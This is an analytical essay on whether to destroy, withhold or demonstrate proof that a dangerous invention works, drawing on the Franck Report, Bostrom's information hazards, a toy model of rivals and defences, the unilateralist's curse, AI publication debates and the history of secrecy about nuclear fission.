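# Whether to destroy or withhold the proof that a dangerous invention works

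## What a working demonstration reveals and what destroying it removes

A proof of concept is a working example, however crude, that shows a thing can be done. Inventors usually want one early because it settles doubts and attracts backers. When the invention is dangerous, settling those doubts may also draw in people who would have stayed out of the field, and some of them may do harm. Physicists in the 1940s, later biologists, and now the companies that build AI models have all had to consider suppression, which means destroying a proof of concept, withholding it, or never carrying out the demonstration. How well suppression works depends on what a rival still has afterwards.

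The Swiss playwright Friedrich Dürrenmatt dramatized this problem in *The Physicists*, which opened in Zurich in February 1962. As Samuel Matlack retells it in The New Atlantis' *The Physicists at Fifty* (2012), the physicist Johann Wilhelm Möbius has worked out a unified field theory and a "Principle of Universal Discovery" that would presumably yield every possible scientific discovery. Fearing what governments would do with his work, he feigns madness and lives in a private sanatorium. Two of his fellow patients turn out to be physicists spying for opposing superpowers. Möbius tells them that he has burned all his notes, and he persuades them to stay in the asylum with him for the safety of mankind. He concludes that "what was once thought can never be unthought" when he learns that Mathilde von Zahnd, the doctor who runs the asylum, copied the notes before he burned them and has already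 founded factories to exploit them.

That claim is too strong if taken literally. If Möbius had burned the notes before anyone copied them, and then kept quiet, the ideas might have been lost when he died, at least until another physicist found them. His plan failed because he destroyed only one copy, and von Zahnd had another and the money to use it.

### Five things a rival may need

A rival may need five things to repeat a dangerous invention: feasibility knowledge (knowing that it can be done, but not how), the recipe (a design, a formula, a genetic sequence), the working object itself, tacit knowledge (skill that comes from practice and not from written instructions), and materials or money. Most serious rivals already have at least one of these. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, writing about harmful biological agents, treat it as a danger in itself when a bad actor who already has the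 idea gains the details, or when someone who already has the intent gains the supplies.

In June 1945, before the first nuclear test, a committee at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, went through much the same inventory for a real weapon. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) considered which American advantages could keep other countries from catching up. They thought scientific secrecy would not work for long, because Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could retrace the American steps within a few years, whatever the United States tried to conceal. They did not expect a uranium monopoly to work either. Western powers controlled the largest known deposits, but the committee thought it very unlikely that the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the world's land, would have no large reserves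 of its own. America's skilled workers and experienced managers would give it more and better bombs, but these would not protect its cities from a surprise attack.

The committee argued that the United States would keep one advantage if it held back from an early demonstration. Other nations would enter the race reluctantly and by guesswork, "without definite knowledge that the 'thing does work'". The committee proposed withholding this knowledge because it had little hope of withholding anything else for long. In 1949, scientific advisers to the American government reasoned similarly about the hydrogen bomb.

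The three kinds of suppression take different items off a rival's list:

| What a rival may need | Destroying the object after a demonstration | Withholding the object and its details | Never demonstrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility knowledge | Stays with everyone who saw or heard of it | Spreads once others learn that the object exists and works | Rivals have to guess |
| Recipe | Survives in notes, copies and memories unless those go too | Out of reach until a leak or a theft | Published theory remains; details that need testing may never exist |
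| Working object | Gone until someone builds another | Still there to steal | Absent if nobody built it; otherwise the same as withholding |
| Tacit knowledge | Stays with the makers | Stays with the makers, whom a rival may hire | The makers miss whatever only a test would teach |
| Materials or money | No direct effect | No direct effect, though a known secret may loosen a sponsor's purse | No effect on materials; sponsors have less reason to pay |

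Destroying the object after a public demonstration is often the weakest option against a capable rival, though it looks like the most drastic. The rival has learned that the object is worth building and could build another. Destruction can be more effective when the object is easy to copy but hard to make from scratch. Anyone who has a virus culture can grow more of it, and anyone who has a trained AI model can run it, without knowing how to produce one. In such cases, destroying every copy may remove a capability that others would struggle to recreate.

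Withholding something mostly makes it harder to get. In a letter reprinted in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener refused to give an inquirer any information about his past work because he did not want to take part in the bombing of defenceless people. He conceded that the inquirer could get the out-of-print material "with sufficient effort", which made his refusal only a formal protest, but he was glad that the material was hard to find.

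Only silence about whether the invention works can limit what others know about its feasibility. If the test is small enough to hide, the inventor can run it in private and be the only one to learn the result. The inventor can also skip the test, which leaves both sides unsure whether the invention works.

### Hazards from true information

Philosophers discuss these dangers in terms taken largely from Bostrom's work. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and so may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, though that can also do harm. Convergence Analysis, a research group, stresses that an information hazard is a risk, so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be one even if the technology later proves safe. Where nobody can point to a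 specific reason for expecting harm, the group prefers the term "potential information hazard", since otherwise the label would apply to all of biology. It also corrects the common misreading that the term covers only knowledge that harms the person who has it, since in the most important cases the knowledge harms other people.

Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific details, and his examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without a detailed specification. His examples are using a fission reaction to make a bomb and growing bacteria across a gradient of antibiotic so that they evolve resistance. He writes that such an idea may be all the guidance a "suitably prepared developer" needs. The case for suppression rests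 on his further remark that sometimes merely demonstrating that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, makes it more likely that someone will set out to replicate it and succeed.

How much a demonstration helps a rival depends on whether the rival is "suitably prepared". A state with physicists, reactors and a treasury can work out the details by itself, so knowing that the invention works may be all it still needs. A small group without a laboratory gains much less from the same news because it lacks the recipe and probably the skill to follow one. Suppressing the demonstration can therefore matter a good deal against such a state and hardly at all against such a group.

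An attention hazard arises when someone draws notice to an idea or data that are already public. Bostrom reasons that an adversary must search through countless ways to do harm to find the effective ones, and that anyone who points to a promising area shortens the search. If a country concentrates its public discussion of defence on viral attacks, it signals that viruses are more promising than conventional explosives. A demonstration can also draw attention to an idea. So can an attempt to suppress it, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable and put more work into it. Bostrom cites Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

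### The argument for suppression

The case for suppressing a dangerous proof of concept has four premises:

1. A demonstration raises rivals' belief that they would succeed.
2. Rivals who are more confident of success invest more.
3. Some of those who invest will misuse the result.
4. Suppression costs less than the misuse it averts.

If all four hold, whoever has the proof should suppress it. None is absurd, but they require different kinds of evidence, and any of them can fail in a particular case.

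Historians can test the claim about belief against letters, minutes and intelligence files that record what rivals thought before and after a demonstration. Experimenters can test it by varying what people know about an earlier success before they try to repeat it. How far belief rises depends on where it started, since a rival who was already nearly sure learns little. This matters for the Chicago committee's proposal, because its members believed that Soviet physicists had grasped the implications of nuclear power five years earlier. A demonstration could still raise belief in such a country, because a physicist may understand fission while the minister who has to pay for the factories is still unsure whether the bomb will explode.

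Evidence of a demonstration's effect on investment comes from budgets, hiring, programme start dates, and statistics on how much follow-up work a disclosure attracts. The history supports the argument less than one might expect. The United States began its bomb programme before anyone had demonstrated a bomb, because suspicion of a rival was enough. According to Franck and colleagues, the main motive was the knowledge that German scientists were working on one, and Bostrom notes that the fear of a German bomb was reasonable at the time but turned out to be unfounded. Demonstrations can also attract funding for reasons that have little to do with feasibility. Bostrom describes the Apollo project as a direct response to the embarrassment that the Soviet satellite Sputnik 1 caused the United States. That prestige would have been at stake whether or not American engineers had ever doubted that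 a satellite could fly.

Whether investors will misuse the result depends on who they are and what they want, so the relevant evidence is who has sought such means before, what they did with them, and what else they could have used. A government racing a rival is a very different case from a lone attacker. Bostrom's account of the danger also includes technologies likely to cause a severe accident, which even careful and well-meaning investors can bring about.

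The claim about what suppression gives up is the hardest to assess, because it compares any good the invention would have done, which people can partly see, with a harm that never happens if suppression works. Bostrom observes that ignorance has its own dangers, often greater than those of knowledge, and that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He cites Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that openness makes a country stronger even in purely military terms, at least in peacetime. In notes appended to the play, Dürrenmatt wrote that "what concerns everyone can only be resolved by everyone", which would rule out Möbius deciding alone. The obvious reply, made in The New Atlantis, is that von Zahnd would presumably have abused the discoveries even if Möbius had published them.

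The Chicago committee's advice on whether to demonstrate the bomb depended on the prospects for international control of nuclear weapons. It advised against an early demonstration only if control was hopeless. If an agreement was possible, the members thought the United States might do best to show the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island, and then offer to renounce it. Keeping the bomb hidden would have ruled this out.

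Bostrom does not recommend a policy based on his typology. He notes milder responses than secrecy, such as investing less in certain research, and leaves open whether society should restrict dangerous knowledge or commit to free inquiry and accept the harm.

### Preventing misuse, delaying it, and buying time for a defence

Suppression prevents misuse altogether only if it holds, and nobody rediscovers the result, for as long as anyone wants it. That is hard to achieve when the result follows from published science. The Chicago committee called it foolish to hope that secrecy about nuclear research could protect the United States for more than a few years.

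Delay is easier to get, but its value depends on what people do with the time. The committee estimated that after a first demonstration other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to catch up if the United States kept working hard. It wanted to put off the race at least until American factories could turn the more abundant isotopes of uranium and thorium into explosive, which would provide a substantial stockpile in about five or six years. Such a delay benefits the country in the lead, but its value to everybody else is more doubtful. Bostrom adds that if a country cannot keep secrets more than about one generation of weapons ahead of its enemy, inventing faster only hurries both sides towards more destructive wars. On that view, a country that is already far ahead should slow its own research, because it cannot hide the results for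 long.

Delaying a dangerous invention is more valuable if the delay lasts until a defence exists, because the same misuse then does less damage. The committee did not expect science to provide a defence against nuclear weapons. The only physical protection it could find was to disperse the country's industry and the population of its large cities. It calculated that ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy nearly everything in an area of 500 square miles or more, so an attack would no longer be worthwhile once no American area of that size held enough industry and people for its loss to cripple the nation. The years before rivals caught up "might be all the time we have" to do this. A government would have gained a great deal by using those years to disperse its cities, whereas building bombs would have left it as exposed as before.

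The choice between destroying the proof, withholding it and never demonstrating the invention also affects work on defences. People developing a vaccine or a software patch may need to examine the dangerous invention, which its holder can share with them privately if it was withheld but not if it was destroyed. An inventor who never ran the demonstration may struggle to persuade anyone to pay for a defence, because sponsors want proof as much as rivals do.

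## When suppression helps: a model of rivals, rediscovery and defence

A small model built for this report shows how the value of a delay depends on the speed of rivals and defenders. Its numbers are made up, so it can show which quantities matter but not how large they are in any real field.

### Which rivals a demonstration brings in

Suppose a rival tries to copy a dangerous invention only if its estimated probability of success, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds the cost of trying. If the prize is worth 100 and the cost is 20, the rival tries once its estimate passes 0.2. At an estimate of 0.1, its expected return is only 10, so it doesn't try. If a demonstration raises the estimate to 0.8, the expected return rises to 80 and the rival tries. A rival whose estimate started at 0.5 would already have been trying, so the demonstration wouldn't change its decision.

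A rival's belief that it would succeed is the probability it gives to the invention being possible, multiplied by the probability that it could build one if so. Suppose a state puts the first at 0.125 and the second at 0.8. Its belief is 0.1, and a demonstration that the invention works raises it to 0.8. A small group without a laboratory might put the first at 0.5 but the second at only 0.1. The same demonstration raises its belief from 0.05 to 0.1, which is still too low.

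A rival can work out how to make an invention from much less than a demonstration that it works. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recounts that the American weapon designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee that one way of making a crude nuclear bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. The physicist Peter Zimmerman read the interview and worked out the design. Taylor had withheld most of the details but had revealed that a simple design existed. Anyone who wanted to use it still needed plutonium, which governments control.

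Warnings can also raise a rival's estimate of the prize. If that estimate rises from 100 to 300 in the example, a rival with a belief of only 0.1 expects 30 and invests, even though nobody has shown that the invention works. Nielsen suspects, but does not try to prove, that something like this happened with AI, where early warnings of danger seem to have inspired several "very power-oriented people" to start what became the leading companies.

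### Rivals against a defence

Now let rivals arrive at a total rate of r per year, where arriving means gaining the ability to misuse the invention, and let a defence take D years. If arrivals are random and the rate stays constant, the chance that nobody arrives before the defence is e^(−rD). The chance that misuse becomes possible first is therefore 1 − e^(−rD). Under suppression, r is roughly the rediscovery rate, the chance per year that someone else reaches the same result independently. (The two numbers are nearly equal when r is small and drift apart as it grows.)

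In a sparse field, one rival is at work, and it reaches the invention at a rate of 0.05 a year. A demonstration draws in nine more like it, so r rises to 0.5. In a crowded field, ten such rivals are already at work and a demonstration draws in only two more, so r rises from 0.5 to 0.6. In both fields, the defence takes five years to build if its builders have not seen the proof and two years if they have.

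| Field | Choice | r (per year) | D (years) | Chance that misuse becomes possible first | Average wait if no defence is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Suppress | 0.05 | 5 | 22% | 20 years |
| Sparse | Demonstrate | 0.5 | 2 | 63% | 2 years |
| Crowded | Suppress | 0.5 | 5 | 92% | 2 years |
| Crowded | Demonstrate | 0.6 | 2 | 70% | 1 year 8 months |

The better choice differs between the two fields because r and D affect the outcome only through their product. A demonstration makes the defence two and a half times faster in both fields. In the sparse field it also makes the rivals ten times faster, so the product rises from 0.25 to 1. In the crowded field it makes them only a fifth faster, so the product falls from 2.5 to 1.2. Demonstrating is the better choice if it speeds up the defenders by a larger factor than the rivals. That is more likely in a crowded field, because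 most of the rivals a demonstration could recruit are already there, while the defenders still have something to learn. The crowded field remains more dangerous, since its odds under the better choice are worse than the sparse field's odds under the worse one.

The result depends on whether the dangerous or the protective technology arrives first. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, Bostrom argues that the order of development can make an important difference even if people will eventually develop every technology they can.

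If no defence is possible, a rival eventually succeeds, and suppression can only delay this. With suppression, the average wait is 1/r years, which is 20 years instead of 2 in the sparse field, and 2 years instead of 1 year and 8 months in the crowded field. Suppression now does better in both fields, but four extra months may not justify the lost benefits and scrutiny. The wait in the sparse field could also be much shorter than the average, with a 22% chance that a rival arrives within the first five years.

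The holder could instead show the proof only to the defenders. If this cut the time needed to build a defence to three years without attracting new rivals, the chance that misuse comes first would drop to 14% in the sparse field, much lower than under either choice in the table. In the crowded field it would be 78%, lower than under suppression but higher than under public demonstration. Private sharing would be the best choice there too if it produced a defence within about 2.4 years. Public demonstration is better only if it reaches useful defenders whom the holder would not have thought to ask or could not have persuaded.

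Several of the model's assumptions favour suppression. It holds r constant, but published science keeps advancing and makes rediscovery easier, so the later years of a delay are less secure than the early ones. It also assumes that the secret never leaks. If the secret in the sparse field leaks directly to a rival at a rate of 0.1 a year, the chance that misuse comes first rises from 22% to 53%, and at a rate of 0.15 suppression has no advantage left. Finally, the model leaves out any good the invention might do.

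The model's other simplifications push its results in different directions. It assumes a defence works completely from the day it is ready, though real defences may be partial and slow to spread. It also treats every rival as a potential misuser, which overstates the danger in a field where many rivals are careful. The values of r are the weakest part of the model. Researchers have measured rediscovery rates for some software flaws and secret patents, but for most inventions the holder has to guess, and for AI the guess depends largely on how many companies are close behind the leader.

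### What helps attackers and what helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, list what a holder would need to estimate to judge whether publishing a piece of research will, on balance, increase or reduce its misuse. They leave out the other benefits of publication, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so a finding that publication would increase misuse is only one input to the decision.

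For attackers, much depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession, and it corresponds to r under suppression. Researchers often argue that some other group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think a researcher should set this argument aside and ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" The model supports this advice. If ten laboratories hold the same result and each publishes because the other nine might, r is high only because all ten reason that way. The advice fits laboratories that share norms and could plausibly act alike. It doesn't address the risk from a hostile state close to the same result, which belongs in r whatever the laboratories agree.

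Attackers must also be able to use what they read, so publication most helps those skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill a "Goldilocks zone". Its limits depend on the kind of knowledge. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have found a result, publishing it helps almost everyone capable of using it. Ready-made code for breaking into a computer extends the zone to people with hardly any skill.

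One AI paper can contain several kinds of knowledge, each useful to different people. The scientific insight helps strong researchers who had not quite reached it. The code matters more to weaker researchers, since a strong team could rebuild it from the paper. The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, help those who could not afford the training. A laboratory can therefore publish some of these and withhold others, depending on whom it is worried about.

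Defenders gain from publication if they learn something new from it. A warning is useful when a system has many hidden weaknesses, and redundant when everyone can see the one obvious way to misuse a technology. The gain also depends on how many more people will start looking for a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how expensive it is to put into use everywhere. Shevlane and Dafoe draw here on earlier work by Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel about whether a government should publish information such as the weaknesses of commercial nuclear power plants. Shapiro and Siegel concluded that the answer depends on how likely terrorists are to have the information already, and on whether the government can use openness to find and fix new weaknesses.

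In software these conditions usually favour disclosure. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, because finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Researchers also tend to warn the software's maker before they tell the public, which is a form of private sharing with the defender.

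Locks are much harder to patch. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He acknowledged that there was no simple and fully effective remedy short of giving up master keys. Owners all over the world would have had to change their locks by hand, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Uranium enrichment is a more extreme case. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing the engineering in the 1960s would have increased the ability of countries such as India and Pakistan to destroy each other's cities. Centrifuge designs would not have helped anyone defend against a nuclear attack, so in the model's terms publication would have raised r and left D unchanged.

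Shevlane and Dafoe wrote partly because AI researchers were borrowing arguments from software security. After OpenAI held back its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, both sides of the dispute used that field's vocabulary, and several teams justified publishing similar models by arguing that defenders need to study an attack. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that this argument does not automatically apply to AI, because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which nobody can change quickly. In one fraud, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. It worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit too useful to give up.

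Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the usual answer, that publishing a model helps others detect its output, is enough, because attackers can train their systems against a detector, and a detector for fake voices might require someone to monitor everybody's calls. They add that the defenders in AI are often large technology companies whose own research teams would probably have reached the insight anyway, so publication may not speed them up much. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in software security. They infer this from the properties of the field, not from measurements. The point about patching is the strongest part of their argument, because it holds even if attackers in AI and in software are equally close behind the researchers.

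### Who should decide

The model has a single holder of the result. In practice several laboratories, or several members of one team, may have it, and any one of them can end the suppression. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this makes publication too likely. Suppose that ten people hold a result that would do more harm than good if it came out. Each judges honestly and independently, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is worthwhile. The chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.9^10, or 35%, which leaves a 65% chance that somebody publishes. With N holders who each have a probability p of making the mistake, the chance that somebody publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

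The most optimistic of the ten decides for everyone, even though nobody in this example is selfish or individually biased towards publishing. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles an auction, where the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win and overpay. One of their historical examples is the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which perhaps four governments knew by the late 1970s. None had divulged it. The staff of the *Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced it together and published it because they believed that secrecy kept nuclear policy out of public scrutiny. Bostrom and his co-authors do not claim to know whether that was a mistake.

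The curse makes suppression less effective than it looks in the table. If ten holders in the sparse field each have that 10% chance of publishing at the outset, the chance that misuse comes before a defence rises from 22% to 49%. That is still lower than the 63% from an open demonstration, but about two-thirds of the benefit of suppression is lost.

A similar problem arises when any one person can block something useful. Bostrom and colleagues mention the veto held by permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. Destroying a proof can also act as a veto. If a team with many rivals has a single working example, and showing it to defenders would reduce the danger, any member who wrongly thinks it should not exist can destroy it. If each of ten members has a 10% chance of making that mistake, there is again a 65% chance that at least one will. A scientist who destroys the work alone,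 as Dürrenmatt's Möbius did, has no safeguard against being more pessimistic than his peers.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone, until the group as a whole no longer leans towards acting. They suggest that holders discuss the decision, though they admit this may require sharing the information whose spread is in dispute. People can also correct for the curse in private, by asking what the initiative would be worth if theirs were the most favourable estimate in the group. Or they can defer to a rule, such as a law or a majority vote, while keeping their own opinion. Among the ten holders above, a simple majority would wrongly choose to publish about once in 7,000 cases.

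A mathematical reply, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, examines the private correction more closely. A rational holder realises that her choice matters only if everyone else stays silent, and that their silence suggests they judged publication harmful. But if all the holders reason this way and stay silent whatever they think, their silence reveals nothing about their opinions, and she has only her own judgement to go on. The solution is for each holder who favours publication to publish only with some probability. For 15 holders who are each right 75% of the time, and who consider wrongly publishing as bad as wrongly withholding, that probability is about 15%.

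Reasoning alone helps, but much less than asking the other holders. If the paper is harmful, naive holders publish it 99% of the time and these careful ones about 43% of the time, while a majority vote gets it wrong less than 2% of the time. These figures all assume that the holders' errors are independent. If the holders trained together and share a blind spot, the curse is weaker because they act more like one person, but a vote also corrects far fewer of their errors.

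A more serious doubt is whether universal conformity would have made history better. Bostrom and colleagues concede that this is not at all clear, since mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed often brought about what people now regard as progress. Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American study of the Vietnam War, if he had deferred to his colleagues. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* starts from this concession to defend acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues reply to this doubt that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past scholars may have been so deferential for other reasons that the curse pushed them closer to the right level of deference. Neither reply settles the matter. But the case for conformity is stronger for publishing a dangerous recipe than for most unpopular acts, because nobody can withdraw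 the recipe afterwards.

Holders who accept the principle still need a procedure for applying it. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes that a committee approve each decision to withhold part of a safety study. Its members would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer independent of the study, and an outside expert in the subject. Where a claim would justify deploying a system or setting policy, Navaie asks for a standing body with recorded minutes, like the boards that review research on human subjects.

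The committee would have to complete and sign a form with five parts:

1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
2. how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do;
3. whether redaction, controlled access or similar measures would reduce the danger;
4. which level of disclosure applies, from full publication through redaction and access for vetted outsiders to delayed release;
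5. a date or condition for looking at the decision again.

Any missing part is a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log would list the kinds of material the committee withheld, the review date, and the members who signed. Anyone could challenge the restriction, the choice of members, or a failure to lift the restriction on time. A new committee, with at least half its members new to the case, would decide the challenge.

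A group decision stops the most optimistic person in a laboratory from deciding alone, which counters the unilateralist's curse within that laboratory. It does not bind other laboratories with the same result, but better decisions in each would still help. Suppose that ten laboratories each have a committee of three who vote by majority, and each member independently has a 10% chance of wrongly favouring release. Each committee then errs 2.8% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the ten publishes is 25%, compared with 65% if one person decided for each laboratory.

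Navaie argues that publishing the existence and basic rationale of a restriction in the log makes it auditable without defeating it. That is right when the danger lies in the details, but sometimes it lies in knowing that something works. Rivals would then learn much of what a laboratory wanted to hide from an entry announcing that it has a method too dangerous to release. The committee would have to delay the entry or keep it vague, making its work harder for outsiders to check. Navaie acknowledges that a laboratory which adopts the wider code alone takes on burdens that its competitors avoid, and suggests that journals, funders and regulators require the code of everyone. Nobody has yet tested whether it improves decisions, and Navaie calls it a proposal and "not a validated intervention".

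### The objection that discoverers are rarely alone

Beren (2023), in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, objects that people who worry about information hazards imagine a lone genius whose discovery nobody else is near. In most sciences, he argues, progress comes from many people building on one another's work. Among researchers on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), he many times heard someone describe an idea as too dangerous to share, and later found that it had been in the machine-learning literature for several years, with mixed results.

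Secrecy makes this mistake hard to correct. Someone who thinks an idea is dangerous has little reason to search the literature for it or test it, and does not show it to critics who could point out that it fails. Claiming to have a dangerous idea also brings status, and "it is impossible to short an infohazard", as Beren puts it, because others cannot discredit an idea they have never seen.

In the model, this corresponds to holders underestimating r. A holder who believes the field is sparse will suppress the proof and expect a 22% chance that misuse comes first. If the field is in fact crowded, the chance is 92%, which is 22 percentage points higher than the 70% it would have been with a demonstration. Suppression has no effect if the idea is already in print, and there is no proof to suppress if the idea does not work.

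With these numbers, the opposite mistake is worse. A holder who mistakes a sparse field for a crowded one will demonstrate the invention and face a 63% chance instead of the 22% that suppression would have given, a loss of 41 points. A holder who is unsure should therefore suppress unless the chance that the field is crowded exceeds about two-thirds. Beren's observations suggest that this chance is often well above two-thirds for ordinary machine learning ideas. But they come from one person's experience, and his sample excludes ideas that nobody ever told him about.

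Fields also differ. Claude Shannon was arguably well ahead of everyone else when he published his mathematical theory of communication in 1948, though historians could argue about how long his lead would have lasted. An average over many ordinary ideas is a poor guide to a result like his.

Beren also argues that safety researchers who keep secrets from one another slow only themselves, because the researchers making AI more capable share their work freely and learn quickly from experiments. In the model, D therefore grows while r stays the same. In the sparse field, secrecy could lengthen the defence from two years to twenty before suppression did worse than demonstration, but in the crowded field suppression does worse once the defence takes more than about 2.4 years.

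The objection also applies to committees. Beren expects a group of trusted insiders to be overwhelmed by requests for judgement, and doubts that the prominent people in a young field will supply most of its insights. Einstein was a patent clerk in 1905, and would have had nothing to build on if a few elite professors had kept theoretical physics to themselves. Navaie's procedure partly answers these concerns because it includes outsiders and requires anyone who claims a hazard to do so under their own name, but it would still take up scarce experts' time.

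Beren supports secrecy in some cases. He thinks someone who finds a completely new technique that makes training a hundred times faster should generally keep it to themselves. He would accept that an idea is hazardous only with strong evidence that it advances AI by more than a typical conference paper, works on real systems at scale, is not already known in the field, and has no particular use for safety. These conditions would screen out most of the false alarms he describes. But to meet them, the holder has to run the demonstration, at least in private, which creates a working example that a rival could steal. That risk is reasonable when the idea is easy to test and guard. A large training run is harder to hide, so a holder who starts one to find out whether an idea is dangerous may no longer be able to keep the answer secret.

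## Wartime cases: nuclear fission and radar-jamming foil

Letters, cables and official reports from the Second World War show why people kept certain inventions secret, in what order events happened, and often what their rivals knew. They cannot show what would have happened if those people had decided differently. For example, the records establish that American physicists withheld a measurement of graphite and that German physicists later gave up on graphite, but whether Germany would have built a reactor with that measurement is a matter of judgement.

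### Szilard's campaign for silence

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which a particle striking a nucleus releases two more, which then strike other nuclei. According to the historian Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent. They also thought his reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

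The discovery in December 1938 that neutrons can split uranium gave Szilard a better candidate. If each split released more than one neutron, a chain reaction might be possible. His surviving letters and cables with Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie), who led the French work in Paris, show how tentatively he raised the alarm. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Joliot that such a reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, but he called the letter "merely a precaution" and promised a cable if physicists in America agreed on any action. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, had answered "Nuts!" when Szilard first suggested secrecy. Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi told Joliot about his own fission work and did not mention secrecy.

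No cable came, and in March Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The French believed that laboratories everywhere were racing them to this result, but Weart found that only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment.

Columbia had meanwhile agreed to hold back its own papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing until everyone was sure that publication was harmless. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists promised support, as did a group in Washington that was also studying fission. Niels Bohr went along with the plan, although he doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep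 the important results from military experts.

Joliot replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard answered that this work concerned only a harmless side effect, a few neutrons that appear seconds after fission, and that the group had since promised to cooperate. Joliot still chose to publish. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account, attributes his refusal to a single letter published in a journal. Joliot gave a broader explanation on 19 April, writing that he had been among the first to understand Szilard's reasons, but that newspapers and journals were already explaining how much energy fission might release. He added that an agreement would work only if it covered every laboratory likely to take up the question.

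His colleagues later recalled other motives. They feared that rivals would publish first, leaving them struggling to raise money for nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have convinced them.

Szilard argued that Columbia should keep silent anyway, since Joliot would have to give in once he saw that the Americans could read his results while withholding their own. But Columbia's senior physicist, George Pegram, decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the American papers went to print.

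On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Weart credits this note with convincing many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Official research programmes followed in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. This is good evidence that a disclosure can bring in investment. In this case the disclosure was only a measurement, and nobody had yet built a reactor.

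It is less clear how much time silence would have gained. The experiment needed ingenuity and a strong radioactive source, so few groups could have repeated it quickly. But German and Soviet physicists were outside the pact and knew that fission was important. According to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), it was also common knowledge in 1939 that a bomb had come closer. Weart writes that the scheme came very close to success, but this seems generous because the agreement could not include Germany, the country it was meant to stop.

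Withholding fission results would also have slowed the work of the scientists who favored doing so. Lew Kowarski, one of Joliot's colleagues, recalls in the Nuclear Museum's *World War II* that the French and American groups used each other's results until the war, in "a kind of collaboration by publication".

### The papers American physicists withheld

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard asked a government committee to act and suggested paying young physicists for the sacrifice of not publishing. But in April 1940 an admiral attending as an observer told him that scientists could censor themselves if they wished.

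In February, Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* to delay publishing his own calculations, which showed that a reactor would probably work. He persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a thesis that was already in proof. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold a measurement of carbon, but Pegram came to agree with Szilard. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper. He had not realised that it described the easiest route to a bomb, which was to use a reactor to turn common uranium into the element later named plutonium.

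Then, in June, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Berkeley reporting the first step of Turner's route. The two physicists who wrote it had not noticed any connection with fission. The protests helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, who had just begun, on his own initiative, to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. A committee of physicists would decide which to withhold, and Breit offered eventual publication with the original date. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission. When Glenn Seaborg's team discovered plutonium in December 1940, it withheld its letters to the journal. They appeared only in 1946, as Bernstein notes in *Secrets*.

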